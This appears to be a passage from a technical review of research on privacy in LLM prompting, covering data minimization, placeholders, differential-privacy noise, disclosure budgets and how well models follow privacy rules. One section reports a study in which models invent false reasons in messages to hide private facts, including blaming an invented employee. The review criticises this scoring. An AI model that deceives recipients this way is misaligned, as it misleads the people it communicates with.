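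Even in the strict mode, two in five sensitive statements got through, mostly because the model failed to detect them. It detected 72.7% of the sensitive statements but kept 17.9% of those, or 13.0% of the total. Adding the 27.3% it missed gives 40.3%, almost exactly the measured leakage. A stricter setting can reduce only the 13.0%, so on these figures, a gate that deleted every statement it detected would still leak more than a quarter of the sensitive statements.

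### Searching for the least disclosure

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2026), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, reversed the question and looked for the most that a user could hide without getting a worse answer. Their procedure can keep each detail, make it vaguer ("a city in the U.S." for New York) or delete it. It works as follows:

1. Take each detail alone, with everything else in place, and try deleting it and making it vaguer. If the answer suffers both times, keep the detail for the rest of the search.
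2. Build the most private version that these tests allow, which deletes most of the remaining details at once.
3. Send it to the model, put the original details back into the answer, and check that the answer is as good as the one to the full prompt.
4. If it is not, create new versions that each give back one detail by one step, from deleted to vague or from vague to exact. Try the most private untested version next, and stop at the first that passes.

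A small model trained for the purpose picks the more private of two versions. Its choice matched that of human raters 71% of the time, and 89% of the time where the raters largely agreed with each other. GPT-4o checks the answers to open-ended requests. An exam question passes only if the model answers it correctly all five times.

In one example, a group of four asked for a travel plan for southern India. The search kept one of the two destinations and both flight dates, made the other destination and the two flight cities vaguer, and deleted the name of the state.

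Zhou and colleagues ran the search for nine models from 2024 and 2025, using 315 chat requests and 218 medical and legal exam questions. The table includes five of the models.

| Model | Deleted, chats | Made vaguer, chats | Kept, chats | Deleted, exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 91.7% |
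| EXAONE Deep 32B | 60.4% | 17.4% | 22.2% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 32.1% |

Stronger models generally needed less detail. They may be better at filling gaps from general knowledge, and a very weak model may give a different answer after almost any change of wording. Size alone does not explain the difference, since the EXAONE model needed more details than a Qwen model less than a quarter as large. The exam figures are probably too favourable because Zhou and colleagues used only questions that all nine models, including the smallest, had answered correctly in five runs. Such questions are easy, and some models may have seen them in training.

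For chats, a test with 90 people supports the automatic judge. When the search allowed no loss of quality, people preferred the answer to the original prompt in 32.6% of judgments and the answer to the reduced prompt in 30.5%, and rated the two equal in the rest. When the search allowed a loss of one point in ten, they preferred the answer to the original prompt in 42.5% of judgments and the answer to the reduced prompt in 26.6%.

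The search measures what is possible but does not protect privacy, because it must send the full prompt to the remote model to get an answer for comparison. A gate used in practice must predict the result without sending the full prompt, and models do this badly. When asked to choose in one pass for a set of chat requests, GPT-5 deleted 13.8% of the details, made 55.7% vaguer and kept the rest. Making details vaguer is also less safe than deleting them. Attacking models recovered 6% to 15% of the details that had been made vaguer, depending on the dataset, compared with 3% to 8% of those that had been deleted.

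Zhou and colleagues attribute this preference for vagueness to the models, since changing the instructions made little difference on chats. The wording mattered more on medical questions. GPT-5 deleted 54.6% of the details with the full instruction and 82.8% without a clause telling it to prefer stronger protection only if quality did not change.

### Putting the names back

In 2025, researchers tested how well quality is preserved when names are hidden in a prompt and restored in the output. They used 300 invented requests for cover letters, business emails and personal introductions. A program replaced the names of people, places and organisations with numbered labels, a language model wrote the text, and the program put the names back. GPT-4o rated the results out of ten.

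| Writer | Original prompt | Labels left in the text | Names restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.95 | 3.09 | 9.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.76 | 3.19 | 8.41 |

The last step, a simple substitution that restores the original details, repairs most of what would otherwise be a severe loss. The researchers also tried adding short descriptions to the labels and replacing the names with false ones. On an average of four ratings (coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance), 12 of the 18 combinations of method and model lost less than one point after restoration. On the single overall score in the table, only 5 did, all with GPT-4o as the writer. GPT-4o was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own prose.

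Descriptions such as "a large software company" raised GPT-4o's score slightly, to 9.70 at best, but a model could guess 54% of the hidden names from them, against 17% with plain labels. False names did worse than labels, even after the real names were put back. A likely reason is that a model that thinks the employer is Microsoft may praise Windows, and the applicant's text would still praise Windows after the name was changed back to Google.

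The same problem limits restoration in general, because it can correct a name but not the reasoning that depended on it. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the most scenic drive from Belgrade to Rome. The remote model receives only a request about a trip from a Balkan city to an Italian one, and suggests the ferry from Dubrovnik to Bari. The local model then builds a route around that suggestion but sends the driver across the Strait of Otranto, well to the southeast of that crossing. The automatic judge gave full marks for usefulness. It also gave full marks for privacy, although the remote model had received the region of departure and the country of arrival.

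### Leaks that a text search misses

*LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways to protect a request and tested four of them fully on 1,300 invented prompts. The four were answering locally, substituting placeholders, having a local model rephrase the text, and adding random word changes under a formal privacy guarantee. The random word changes helped little. The best combination answered what it could on the user's machine and applied placeholders and rephrasing to the rest. On prompts full of names and numbers, it let no labelled detail through word for word.

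Most of that success came from sending very little. The local model handled 94.4% of those prompts itself, but only 38.0% of the prompts with program code, where 12.3% of the details still leaked. Agyemang and colleagues did not measure the quality of the local answers, so they have no utility figures for this combination. They measured quality only for placeholders, where a judge preferred the answer produced from the unprotected prompt in 75% to 80% of cases. Small models wrote and judged these answers, and the researchers describe no step that restored the original values, so the loss of quality could be much smaller in a complete system.

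Agyemang and colleagues compared exact and semantic leakage in prompts that identify people without naming them, such as one about a company's finance chief whose wife works for a competitor. When placeholders replaced details in the prompts, 11.4% of the identifying phrases survived word for word. But a judge model classified 95% of a sample of 20 protected prompts as still identifying the person or organisation. When the prompts were also rephrased, the figure was 100%. They conclude that no rewriting can remove this kind of information without making the prompt useless.

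Their evidence is weaker than their conclusion. The judge was a model with 3 billion parameters that was given the correct answer, and it also gave 95% for prompts with no protection. A judge that nearly always answers yes would produce the same results. The judge Ma and colleagues tested was similarly insensitive to protection. The exact figure surely understates what a reader could learn from these prompts, but 20 verdicts from this judge cannot show by how much.

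### When the recipient asks again

When a privacy limit protects the user from other people rather than from the model's operator, the recipient of a message can reply. In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models draft messages for users in 792 situations, such as asking a manager for time off to attend a job interview elsewhere. The model could leave the reason out (suppression), give a vague reason, or invent a false one, which they call pseudonymization. Another model played the recipient and sent two follow-up messages. An attacking model then tried to work out the private facts.

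| Strategy | Exact facts inferred after one message | After the follow-ups | Usefulness (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 27.4% | 33.6% | 0.95 |
| Suppression | 9.6% | 17.9% | 0.82 |
| Vague reason | 13.7% | 25.5% | 0.81 |
| False reason | 15.2% | 19.1% | 0.94 |

Xiao and colleagues report that suppression looks best on a single message and that false reasons become the most robust strategy under questioning. Leakage did rise least with false reasons, which overtook vague ones. But suppression still leaked less on average, although the gap between it and false reasons shrank from 5.6 points to 1.2, and only one of the seven models leaked less with false reasons. On a combined score for privacy and usefulness, false reasons were ahead of suppression both before and after questioning.

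Their explanation is that evasive messages make people ask more questions, and each further reply is another chance to reveal private information. That is plausible, but they partly guaranteed it by telling the simulated recipient to ask again if a reply was vague or avoided the point.

The usefulness score also does not measure honesty. It records whether the user achieved their goal and whether the recipient seemed satisfied, and a convincing lie scores well on both. Xiao and colleagues say that the method should change only facts about the user. But in their worked example, when a partner asks about a colleague's disciplinary case, the model receives full marks for a reply that blames an invented employee for a different incident.

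### Which tasks pay for removal

When a prompt contains many irrelevant details, removing some of them can improve the response. *When More Data Is Not Enough* (2026) gives firmer evidence of this than the small gains in Liu and colleagues' table. It tested product recommendations for a customer who wanted bedroom furniture. Each relevant piece of context raised the appropriateness of the result by 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each irrelevant piece lowered it by 0.034, with margins of error that excluded zero. The model ignored irrelevant context about sofas, considered candles but then dropped them, and included wallpaper in its final recommendation. Removing the context about sofas would therefore have protected the customer's privacy without making the recommendation worse, while removing the context about wallpaper would have improved it.

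Chat assistants that hold a user profile show the same weakness. In an example from *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), a user asked about the time value of money, a standard idea in finance, and the answer brought up the user's inheritance, stress and the death of a grandparent.

Removing details reduces performance most on questions about a named person or organisation. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) replaced names across several benchmarks and found that performance fell most on one that requires a model to combine facts from several retrieved documents and ignore irrelevant ones. It also suggests that performance may fall more for more capable models, which seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues. Both findings can be true, because a strong model knows more about a named company and can't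 use that knowledge once the name is removed, but it is also better at answering a personal request without the personal details.

For personal requests, how much hiding a detail harms the response depends mainly on how the model uses that detail. Hiding names and addresses that the model only copies does little harm if a local program restores them. Hiding details that determine the content of the answer, such as who is coming, how much money there is or which illness needs treatment, does much more harm, and restoring them afterwards often doesn't repair the answer. General questions seldom need personal details.

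*Redakto* (2026), which presents a redaction tool, reports that in most cases the redacted texts were not substantially less useful, even after accounting for how many private details they contained. That may well hold for an ordinary mix of texts, but removing a diagnosis would still harm a patient's appeal that depends on it.

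## Experiments that vary a numerical privacy setting

Some systems set the strictness of their privacy limits with a number, such as a cap on total disclosure, a detection threshold or an amount of random noise. Researchers can run the same tasks at several values and record leakage and utility at each. This shows where stricter limits start to reduce utility, which a comparison of one strict and one loose setting cannot show.

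Such an experiment can also test whether a stricter limit improves compliance, but only if a language model enforces the limit. In this design, a judged budget, the model receives the number and decides which disclosures the limit allows, so it can make mistakes, and it may make fewer under a tight limit than under a loose one. With a hard budget, a program blocks any disclosure that would exceed the limit, so compliance is complete at every setting.

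### A cap on total disclosure

The fullest sweep comes from Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, whose title stands for "minimum-necessary communication". Their system controls what agents in a team tell each other. In a scheduling task, for example, one agent knows why a user is unavailable, but the coordinator needs only a free slot. The application supplies a list of possible messages, from a full explanation to a bare confirmation, and the system chooses among them as follows:

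1. Discard messages that the rules forbid or that would not let the recipient do its part of the task.
2. Estimate how much each remaining message would add to what an observer could infer from the conversation so far.
3. Send the least revealing message, provided that the running total stays within a budget B.
4. If no message fits, hand the private part of the work to a trusted program, ask the user, or abstain.

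The charge for a message d after a history H is max(0, r(H + d) − r(H)), where r is the estimated risk of the whole conversation. A message that does not raise the estimated risk has a charge of zero.

Xu and colleagues ran 200 scenarios on each of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, for 600 runs per budget. They then tested how accurately five attack programs could infer the private facts, once from the public output alone and once from the public output and internal messages together. They measured leakage as the largest gain in accuracy that any program got from the internal messages.

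| Budget B | Task success | Leakage (points) | Abstention | Delegation | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 1.2 | 24.6% | 18.4% | 0.084 |
| 0.2 | 49.2% | 2.1 | 17.1% | 13.2% | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 3.5 | 9.4% | 7.8% | 0.331 |
| 1.0 | 56.7% | 4.8 | 5.2% | 4.3% | 0.507 |
| 2.0 | 56.5% | 6.2 | 4.7% | 3.8% | 0.563 |

An operator who starts at 2.0 can tighten the budget to 1.0 and reduce leakage without losing any task success. Tightening it to 0.5 lowers success by about 2 points and leakage by 1.3 points. The next two steps lower success by about 6 and 7 points, but leakage by only 1.4 and 0.9 points. Success probably falls faster at tight settings because a loose budget seldom forces a different choice. The average run used only 28% of its budget at the loosest setting, compared with 84% at the tightest.

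Much of the drop in success came from runs in which the system abstained. If an abstention never counts as a success, the system succeeded in 56% of the runs in which it did not abstain at the tightest budget, and in 60% at a budget of 1.0. Leakage was three quarters lower at the tightest budget than at 1.0, a larger drop than the extra abstention and delegation would explain if those runs were typical. Either the system also chose less revealing messages, or the runs it abstained from or delegated were the riskiest.

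Even the tightest budget did better than no limit. In a separate comparison, agents that shared everything succeeded in 37.3% of runs and leaked 32.6 points. This does not show that sharing less information helped, because the budgeted system also used a different message format. Shorter text alone does not explain the difference either, since a system that rewrote messages as short summaries succeeded in only 32.5% of runs. The budgeted system succeeded in 47.3% of runs in the same comparison, but in 54.8% in the sweep at the setting that Xu and colleagues recommend. The two versions probably differed, because the sweep recorded delegation and the comparison did not. The order of the settings is therefore more reliable than the exact success rates.

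The program blocked any message that would have exceeded its run's budget, so compliance with the budget was 100% throughout and could not improve. The sweep is good evidence about utility and leakage, but not about compliance.

In *PLANTWIN*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar curve with another hard budget. Their system lets a remote model plan work on private files using only a graph of labels, such as a file's type and general purpose. A local program counts each label against that file's budget. They scored plans from 0 to 1 by how well the chosen actions matched the expected ones.

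| Budget relative to the default | Plan quality |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.513 |
| 0.5 | 0.639 |
| 0.75 | 0.801 |
| 1.0 | 0.801 |
| 1.5 | 0.783 |

No password, key or other raw private item reached the remote model at any setting, but an attacker who saw all of a file's labels picked the file out of 15 candidates 94.1% of the time. Yu and colleagues report that leakage fell as the budget rose above 0.75, but they measure leakage as the fraction of the budget used. Multiplying that fraction by the budget gives 0.58, 0.63 and 0.70 of the default budget at the three loosest settings, so disclosure kept rising after plan quality had stopped improving.

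A cumulative budget also becomes stricter as a session goes on. When Yu and colleagues used one budget across 58 tasks, average plan quality hardly changed overall, but it fell from 0.753 to 0.520 on coding tasks, which accessed the same files repeatedly.

### A threshold that changed nothing

Ma and colleagues instead varied how confident a detector must be before their gate hides a detail. They tested seven thresholds from 0.30 to 0.80 on 256 prompts built from 32 templates. At every threshold, 12.5% of the private details remained readable. Answer quality stayed between 95% and 97% of that for unprotected prompts, and was slightly lower at the strict end.

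The result was flat because every private detail that the detector recognised scored above the whole tested range, so all seven thresholds hid the same details. The detector gave 73% of the words or word pieces a score below 0.30 and 21% a score above 0.80, with none between 0.70 and 0.80. The one in eight details that stayed readable were ones it had missed. Each of the test's eight categories of information also made up one in eight prompts, so the detector may have missed one category entirely.

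The threshold model assumed that private details and harmless words have overlapping scores, so that every change of threshold changes which private details are hidden. In this experiment, lowering the threshold within the tested range could only hide more harmless words. An operator who chose the strict setting would have slightly reduced quality without gaining any privacy. Reducing exposure would have required a better detector or a threshold far outside the tested range. This was also a hard limit, because a program applied the threshold.

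### Differential privacy and epsilon

Other systems add random noise, and the number that controls it is usually ε (epsilon), the parameter of differential privacy. A randomised program M is ε-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring inputs x and x′ and any set of outputs S,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

In a database, neighbours are usually two versions that differ in one person's record. The relevant form for a prompt is local differential privacy. The program adds noise on the user's side, and x and x′ are any two values the user might have. At ε = 0 the output reveals nothing about the value, and at ε = 1 no output can be more than about 2.7 times as likely under one value as under another.

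This requirement is severe when the model has to use the number. Suppose salaries range from zero to $200,000. A standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale equal to the range divided by ε. At ε = 1, the noise would raise or lower a salary by more than about $139,000 half the time.

Metric differential privacy relaxes the requirement by replacing ε in the exponent with ε · d(x, x′), where d(x, x′) is the distance between the values x and x′. Similar values remain hard to tell apart, but protection weakens as the distance grows. If d is measured in thousands of dollars, Laplace noise with a scale of $1,000/ε meets the requirement. At ε = 0.1, a salary of $60,000 might be sent as $54,000.

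| ε per $1,000 | Half of the errors are below | Most an output can favour $60,000 over $65,000 | Most it can favour $60,000 over $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $13,900 | 1.3 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.1 | $6,900 | 1.6 times | 55 times |
| 0.5 | $1,400 | 12 times | 485 million times |

The noise hides the exact salary but not the general level of income. The value of ε is hard to interpret without its unit, since 0.1 per $1,000 is the same setting as 0.0001 per dollar.

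### Noise on numbers

In *Prϵϵmpt*, Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues divide private values into two groups. When only a value's format matters to the answer, as with names, card numbers and passport numbers, a local program encrypts the value into another of the same format, so a 16-digit card number becomes a different 16-digit number. The program decrypts these values when they appear in the answer. When the model has to reason with the size of a value, such as an age or a salary, the program adds metric noise, which it cannot remove afterwards. In their example, a user who asks for a savings plan on $12,000 a month might send $11,500 instead. The system does not cover facts that depend on the wording of a prompt, such as a description of someone's mental health.

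Protection had little effect on answers when the task only passed values from the prompt to the answer. Translations scored almost the same with and without protection, and answers to questions that required looking up a fact or comparing two card balances were 100% correct. Accuracy depended on the format of the substitute values. On 31 lookup questions, it fell to 77% when the substitutes had the wrong length and to 71% when they were random strings.

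Adding noise harmed calculations more. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues added noise to every figure except the years in a set of company reports, then asked GPT-4o questions that needed arithmetic. Without noise, the median error was zero.

| ε | Median error in the answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 7.8% |
| 1.0 | 4.1% |
| 2.0 | 2.4% |

The results show no plateau like the one Xu and colleagues found, because the noise enters every calculation even at a loose setting. The sweep measured these errors but not leakage. The protection comes from a mathematical guarantee that covers only values the system's recogniser finds, so a salary that the recogniser misses is sent unchanged at any ε.

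How much the noise harms a result also depends on the formula that uses it. Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, computed eight medical scores from noisy measurements of 200 men per score and checked which risk class each man fell into. At ε = 0.1, with separate noise on each release, the error in risk class was 1.5% for a vascular score and 31% for a score of insulin resistance. (In scores with three classes, a move to the next class counts as half an error.)

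They also show that a nominal ε can overstate the protection. If a program adds fresh noise each time a service asks for the same value, the service can combine the answers and cancel much of the noise. In their simulation, an attacker's average error in reconstructing the measurements fell from 10.2% after one request to 3.2% after sixteen, although ε for each release stayed the same. They fix this by adding noise to each measurement once and answering every later request with that noisy value. The attacker's error then stayed at 13.2% across repeated requests.

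This also improved utility, because a program that releases each measurement only once can use the whole conversation's privacy budget on that release. With the total budget held equal, the average error in the scores at ε = 0.1 fell from 20.3% to 7.8%. The result held up in 21,600 sessions with an agent built on GPT-5.4 nano. The change in design thus improved accuracy more than doubling ε did under separate noise, which reduced the error only to 12.3%.

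### Noise on words

Applying the metric version to text requires a distance between words. Language models represent each word or word piece as a long list of numbers called an embedding, and words with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings. A widely cited method published in 2020 by Oluwaseyi Feyisetan and colleagues adds noise to a word's embedding, then outputs the word whose embedding is nearest to the result.

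In *Preempting Text Sanitization Utility in Resource-Constrained Privacy-Preserving LLM Interactions*, Carpentier, Asghar and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce earlier published results and found that the outcome depends on how the program searches for the nearest word. An exact search compares the noisy point with every word, while an approximate search is faster but sometimes misses the nearest one. They added noise to the word "encryption" 1,000 times at ε = 19. The approximate search returned the original word 315 times, and the exact search returned it 995 times. Across about 320,000 words, the exact search returned the original more than 99% of the time at ε of 25 or higher. The approximate search returned it about 11% of the time at ε = 25 and 40% at ε = 50, close to the published results.

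The 2020 paper describes only an exact search, but code from the same institution uses an approximate one, so Carpentier and colleagues suspect that the original experiments did too. If so, most of the apparent protection came from errors in the approximate search, not from the noise. Returning the original word almost every time does not break the formal guarantee, because that guarantee is very weak at these settings. For two words one unit apart, ε = 19 allows the probabilities of producing the same output to differ by a factor of up to e^19, or about 180 million.

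Carpentier and colleagues then tested summaries of news articles using a corrected method, which picks at random among the neighbours of the word it finds. They scored each summary by its similarity to the original article. Up to ε = 250, the method changed 99.9% of the word pieces and every model's summaries were useless, with average similarity no higher than 0.12. Quality rose steeply from about 300, and the two strongest models levelled off at around 1,000. The stronger models also tolerated more noise, passing a similarity of 0.7 at ε = 650, while the three small ones passed it only at 1,150, 1,450 and 1,750.

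Scores varied widely between prompts around these averages. At ε = 500, a fifth of the summaries scored below 0.25 and another fifth above 0.62, so an operator who picks that setting cannot predict how a particular user's summary will score. The operator also cannot assume that the same ε will have the same effect in another system, because distances between words differ between embedding models.

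### A number that a model has to interpret

In all the systems so far, a program enforces the setting. In *VAGUE-Gate* (Hemmat, Moqadas and colleagues, 2025), a language model judges how much to remove. The gate rewrites documents before a model uses them to answer questions, and the paper presents it as another application of local differential privacy. The paper's proof assumes that the gate drops each private fact at random with probability 1 − ε, so at ε = 0.3 it would drop 70% of them. The published prompt instead gives a language model the value of ε and tells it to rewrite the text "with vagueness ε". Further prompts ask for still vaguer versions, with more rounds at smaller ε.

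The guarantee would fail even if the gate did drop facts at random. Suppose a text contains a diagnosis, which the gate keeps with probability 0.3. A neighbouring text without the diagnosis cannot produce an output that contains it. The definition then requires 0.3 to be no more than e^ε times zero, which is impossible for any ε.

Hemmat and colleagues report that at ε = 0.3 the gate cuts word-for-word leakage by 70% and leakage of meaning by 1.8 points on a five-point scale, while keeping 91% of the answers' faithfulness to the documents. Their detailed results are less favourable. With GPT-4o-mini, leakage of meaning fell by about 0.9 points, from 3.05 to 2.19, and the largest drop for any of the four models was about 1.5. The word-matching leak rate at this setting averaged 42% across the models, which would be a 58% reduction even if the unprotected rate were 100%, and a smaller one otherwise.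 The relevance of GPT-4o-mini's answers also fell, from 0.793 to 0.511.

The sweep gives the following results for two of the models:

| ε | GPT-4o-mini: relevance | GPT-4o-mini: leak rate | Llama 3.1 70B: relevance | Llama 3.1 70B: leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.515 | 59.7% | 0.317 | 35.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.511 | 61.8% | 0.128 | 20.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.539 | 63.4% | 0.367 | 42.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.581 | 64.4% | 0.408 | 43.7% |
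| 1.0 | 0.642 | 65.1% | 0.482 | 45.2% |

For GPT-4o-mini, a tenfold change in ε moved the leak rate by only about five points. For Llama, tightening ε from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the leak rate by more than 15 points. A likely explanation is that Llama often failed to answer at 0.3, where its relevance score was also far lower. When a simple filter blacked out the private details, Llama scored zero for relevance and close to the minimum for leakage, which is what a series of refusals would produce. The rewritten text is a less likely cause, because the published algorithm makes the 0.1 version by further rewriting the 0.3 version, which should not add private facts.

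This is the only one of these sweeps in which a model could have disobeyed the setting, but it cannot test the paradox either. Hemmat and colleagues measured leakage and answer quality but did not check whether each rewritten text was as vague as the prompt asked. They could hardly have counted violations, because the prompt does not define which details a vagueness of 0.3 permits.

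## Experiments that tighten a written rule in steps

A model can break a written rule in its prompt, so an experiment that tightens the rule can measure compliance as well as leakage. The cleanest design keeps the person and the task the same and changes only how much detail the rule allows. For example, if the rule first allows the person's state and then only their country, "California" becomes a violation. Other experiments forbid the same details but state the prohibition more clearly. Replacing "share as little as possible" with a list of four forbidden fields sounds stricter, but it may forbid nothing new and only clarify the original rule.

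### A ceiling on detail

Fujita and colleagues ran the most direct test of tighter rules. They arranged the values of four attributes in trees from coarse to fine: geography (continent, country, state, city), occupation (sector, field, role cluster, job), age (life phase, decade, exact age), and race and ethnicity (broad heritage, ethnic group, specific ethnicity). GPT-4o wrote invented profiles that each contained one of these values. The researchers combined the profiles with 10 to 19 tasks per attribute and with rules that set the finest level an answer could reveal. This gave 16,105 prompts, including some without a rule, for comparison. Eleven models answered all of them.

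In one prompt, the model plays a human resources assistant and reads the profile of Leila Chen, a product manager who grew up in San Francisco. Its task is to summarise her professional background in three bullet points. Under the rule, it may mention her country if the task requires it, but not her state or city. "Based in the United States" follows the rule. "From California" breaks it without giving the city, and "from San Francisco" reveals the private value.

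A judge model then reads the answer and lists the places, ages or jobs that a reader could identify or infer from it. A program finds those values in the tree and compares them with the ceiling. The judge sees neither the private value nor the rule, so a strict rule cannot make its judgments harsher.

On average, 10.0% of the answers that could break their rule did. Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest rate, at 6.5%, and GPT-4o mini the highest, at 13.2%. Based on the published rates, roughly three quarters of the violations concerned occupation, so the overall average is a poor guide to the other attributes. The table gives the violation rates for profiles with the most specific private values.

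| Finest level the rule allows | Occupation (job) | Geography (city) | Age (exact age) | Race and ethnicity (specific ethnicity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role cluster or state | 15.7% | 0.7% | – | – |
| Field, country, decade or ethnic group | 24.6% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Sector, continent, life phase or broad heritage | 35.6% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Nothing (full ban) | 30.8% | 8.6% | 16.6% | 0.5% |

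Within each column the profiles and tasks stay the same, so the differences come from the rule. Tightening the rule by one level made compliance worse in seven of the ten steps and better in the other three, once by only 0.1 points. The two clear improvements were in the last step for occupation and the last step for race and ethnicity. A full ban had the lowest violation rate only for race and ethnicity. The results therefore contradict the idea that models generally obey a stricter rule better.

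In both exceptions, the models also revealed less by a fixed standard. The share of answers that revealed more than the person's sector fell from 35.6% under the sector ceiling to at most 30.8% under the full ban. The second figure is an upper limit because it also includes answers that revealed only the sector. Likewise, the share that revealed more than a broad heritage fell from 1.8% to at most 0.5%. These steps meet the condition for the paradox, that behaviour must shift by more than the newly forbidden share.

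### Why the bans had different results

Race and ethnicity may be the easiest attribute to leave out, because a model can usually comply by avoiding a few words. When models broke the rules on race and ethnicity, they used the private word itself in 87% of cases, compared with 5% for geography and age and 10% for occupation. The judge's instructions also make compliance easier, since in the main results a name or a link to a country does not count as revealing ethnicity.

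The wording of the ceilings may also matter. Nearly all the ceilings for other attributes allow a mention only if the task requires it. The ceilings for race have no such condition and are worded as an instruction to use "only broad racial-category references at most". The model could read this as an invitation to mention race, which a ban removes. The drop is small in absolute terms. The sample counts imply roughly 80 violations under the heritage ceiling and 22 under the ban, out of about 4,400 answers under each rule.

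For geography, much of the jump to 8.6% may come from how the judge scores names. Under the continent ceiling, only 0.9% of answers revealed a country or anything finer. Unless the ban made the models' answers more specific, most of the additional violations must have revealed only the continent. The judge is told to count a name that clearly signals ancestry, such as Li Ming, as revealing a continent. An answer that uses such a name can therefore break the ban without mentioning a place, though it would satisfy every other rule. Fujita and colleagues do not report how many violations arose this way.

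Age has a similar problem, because a career summary can reveal a life phase without mentioning age. The judge counts forty-five years of work experience as showing that a person is a senior, so a model that fully obeyed the ban would have to leave out long careers as well as ages. The judge's instructions are also inconsistent about inferring age from career facts. In one example, a degree and seven years of experience place a person in their thirties, but under a separate rule such facts do not identify a decade. Fujita and colleagues acknowledge that this inconsistency may have pushed their age results towards finer levels.

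The high violation rate under the sector ceiling for occupation may partly arise because models and the benchmark define "sector" differently. The benchmark's tree classifies business as a sector and finance as a narrower field within it. A model that writes "works in finance" may be treating finance as a sector, but the program would count a violation. A full ban removes this ambiguity, which could explain why compliance improved at that step after worsening at the previous two.

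### Leaks of the exact value

The violation rates combine exact leaks with the more common semantic leakage. Fujita and colleagues do not publish the number of exact leaks under each ceiling, but some of these rates can be calculated from their table. When the ceiling is one level above the private value, every violation reveals the value itself, because there is no level between them. This happened in 0.7% of answers for cities, 15.7% for jobs, 0.7% for exact ages and 1.6% for specific ethnicities.

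Under the stricter rules, the rate of exact leaks cannot exceed the total violation rate, so models named or implied the city in at most 0.6% of answers under the country ceiling, and the specific ethnicity in at most 0.5% under the ban on race. That ban therefore reduced exact leaks by at least two thirds. For jobs and ages, the violation rates under the stricter rules are too high to show whether exact leaks fell. Exact leaks may have fallen at every step while violations rose, because the stricter rules also counted vaguer answers as violations.

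### How far to trust the judge

The GPT-4o judge's label for level of detail matched the human label on 86.7% of 400 answers. The judge was much less reliable at finding violations, which were rare. Among 289 answers that could break a rule, people found 24 violations, and the judge's violation label differed from theirs on about 21 of the 289. Many of these errors cancel out in averages, and no rate changed by more than one point when Fujita and colleagues corrected for judge error.

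A one-point error is still larger than the differences between the geography ceilings and nearly as large as the improvement for race. It is far too small to explain the rise in violations for occupation or the jumps under the bans on age and geography, though the correction takes the judge's rules about names and careers as given. The average violation rate also depends heavily on the standard for inference, falling from 10.0% to 1.9% if only explicit statements and their strict logical consequences count. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, followed the same instructions and put the average at 13.7%.

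### When the task asks for what the rule forbids

The task affected compliance more than the choice of model did. Under the ban on occupational information, violation rates ranged from 0.2% for productivity advice to 68.7% for describing someone's background. The rate was 2.6% for drafting networking questions and 57.7% for suggesting certifications in the person's field. Fujita and colleagues call the difficult cases task-constraint conflicts, because the user asks for information that the rule tells the model to withhold.

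Only 1.6% of these answers mentioned the conflict, and most broke the rule. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a privacy instruction, because a user may ask for the forbidden information without trying to get around the rule.

Conflict between the task and the rule also complicates the finding that the occupation ban worked better than the sector ceiling. When the task was to describe a person's background, 68.7% of answers contained violations under the ban, compared with 61.0% under the ceiling. A ban may help when the model can avoid the banned subject but fail when the task requires discussing it. An operator choosing between the two would therefore need to know what users are likely to request.

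However, a conflict does not always lead to a violation. Eight of the thirteen race and ethnicity tasks in the main results concerned the person's background, and one explicitly asked the model to introduce the person's experience with, for example, Asian heritage. Violations under the ban were so rare that, even if they all came from that one task, more than nine in ten answers to it complied. Models can evidently follow a ban that conflicts with the user's request when they only need to leave out a label, but they have more trouble when most of the profile indicates the forbidden fact, as a description of someone's duties indicates their job.

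Some violations came from quoted text. In one case, a user asked for edits to a profile under a full ban on mentioning age. The model proposed a new sentence without the age, but it broke the rule by first quoting the original, which described a "40-year-old software architect". A program that checks the finished answer for ages could easily catch this kind of mistake.

### What the rules changed in the answers

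The models responded to the rules even though violation rates rose. Fujita and colleagues compared 113,494 pairs of answers in which the same model did the same task for the same profile, once with a rule and once without. In 51,122 of the pairs, the answer without the rule revealed more than the rule allowed. Adding the rule brought 81.7% of those answers into compliance.

In the other 9,346 pairs, the model still broke the rule:

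| Effect of adding the rule | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The answer revealed the same level of detail | 4,891 |
| The answer became vaguer, but not vague enough | 4,312 |
| The answer became more specific | 143 |

In nearly half of these failures, therefore, the model became more careful but still broke the rule. Counting only violations would make these cases look the same as those in which the rule had no effect. The comparison pools all the ceilings, so it does not show how behaviour changed from one step to the next.

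Explicit permission greatly increased disclosure. When a prompt allowed specific details "where relevant", the share of answers that revealed anything about the attribute rose from 38.0% to 75.0% on tasks that did not need it, and from 64.4% to 80.8% on tasks that did. Models therefore disclose less when the prompt doesn't mention disclosure than when it allows it, so an experiment that uses explicit permission as its baseline will make any restriction look more effective. The models that followed restrictions best also responded most strongly to permission, perhaps because they are more sensitive to instructions of either kind.

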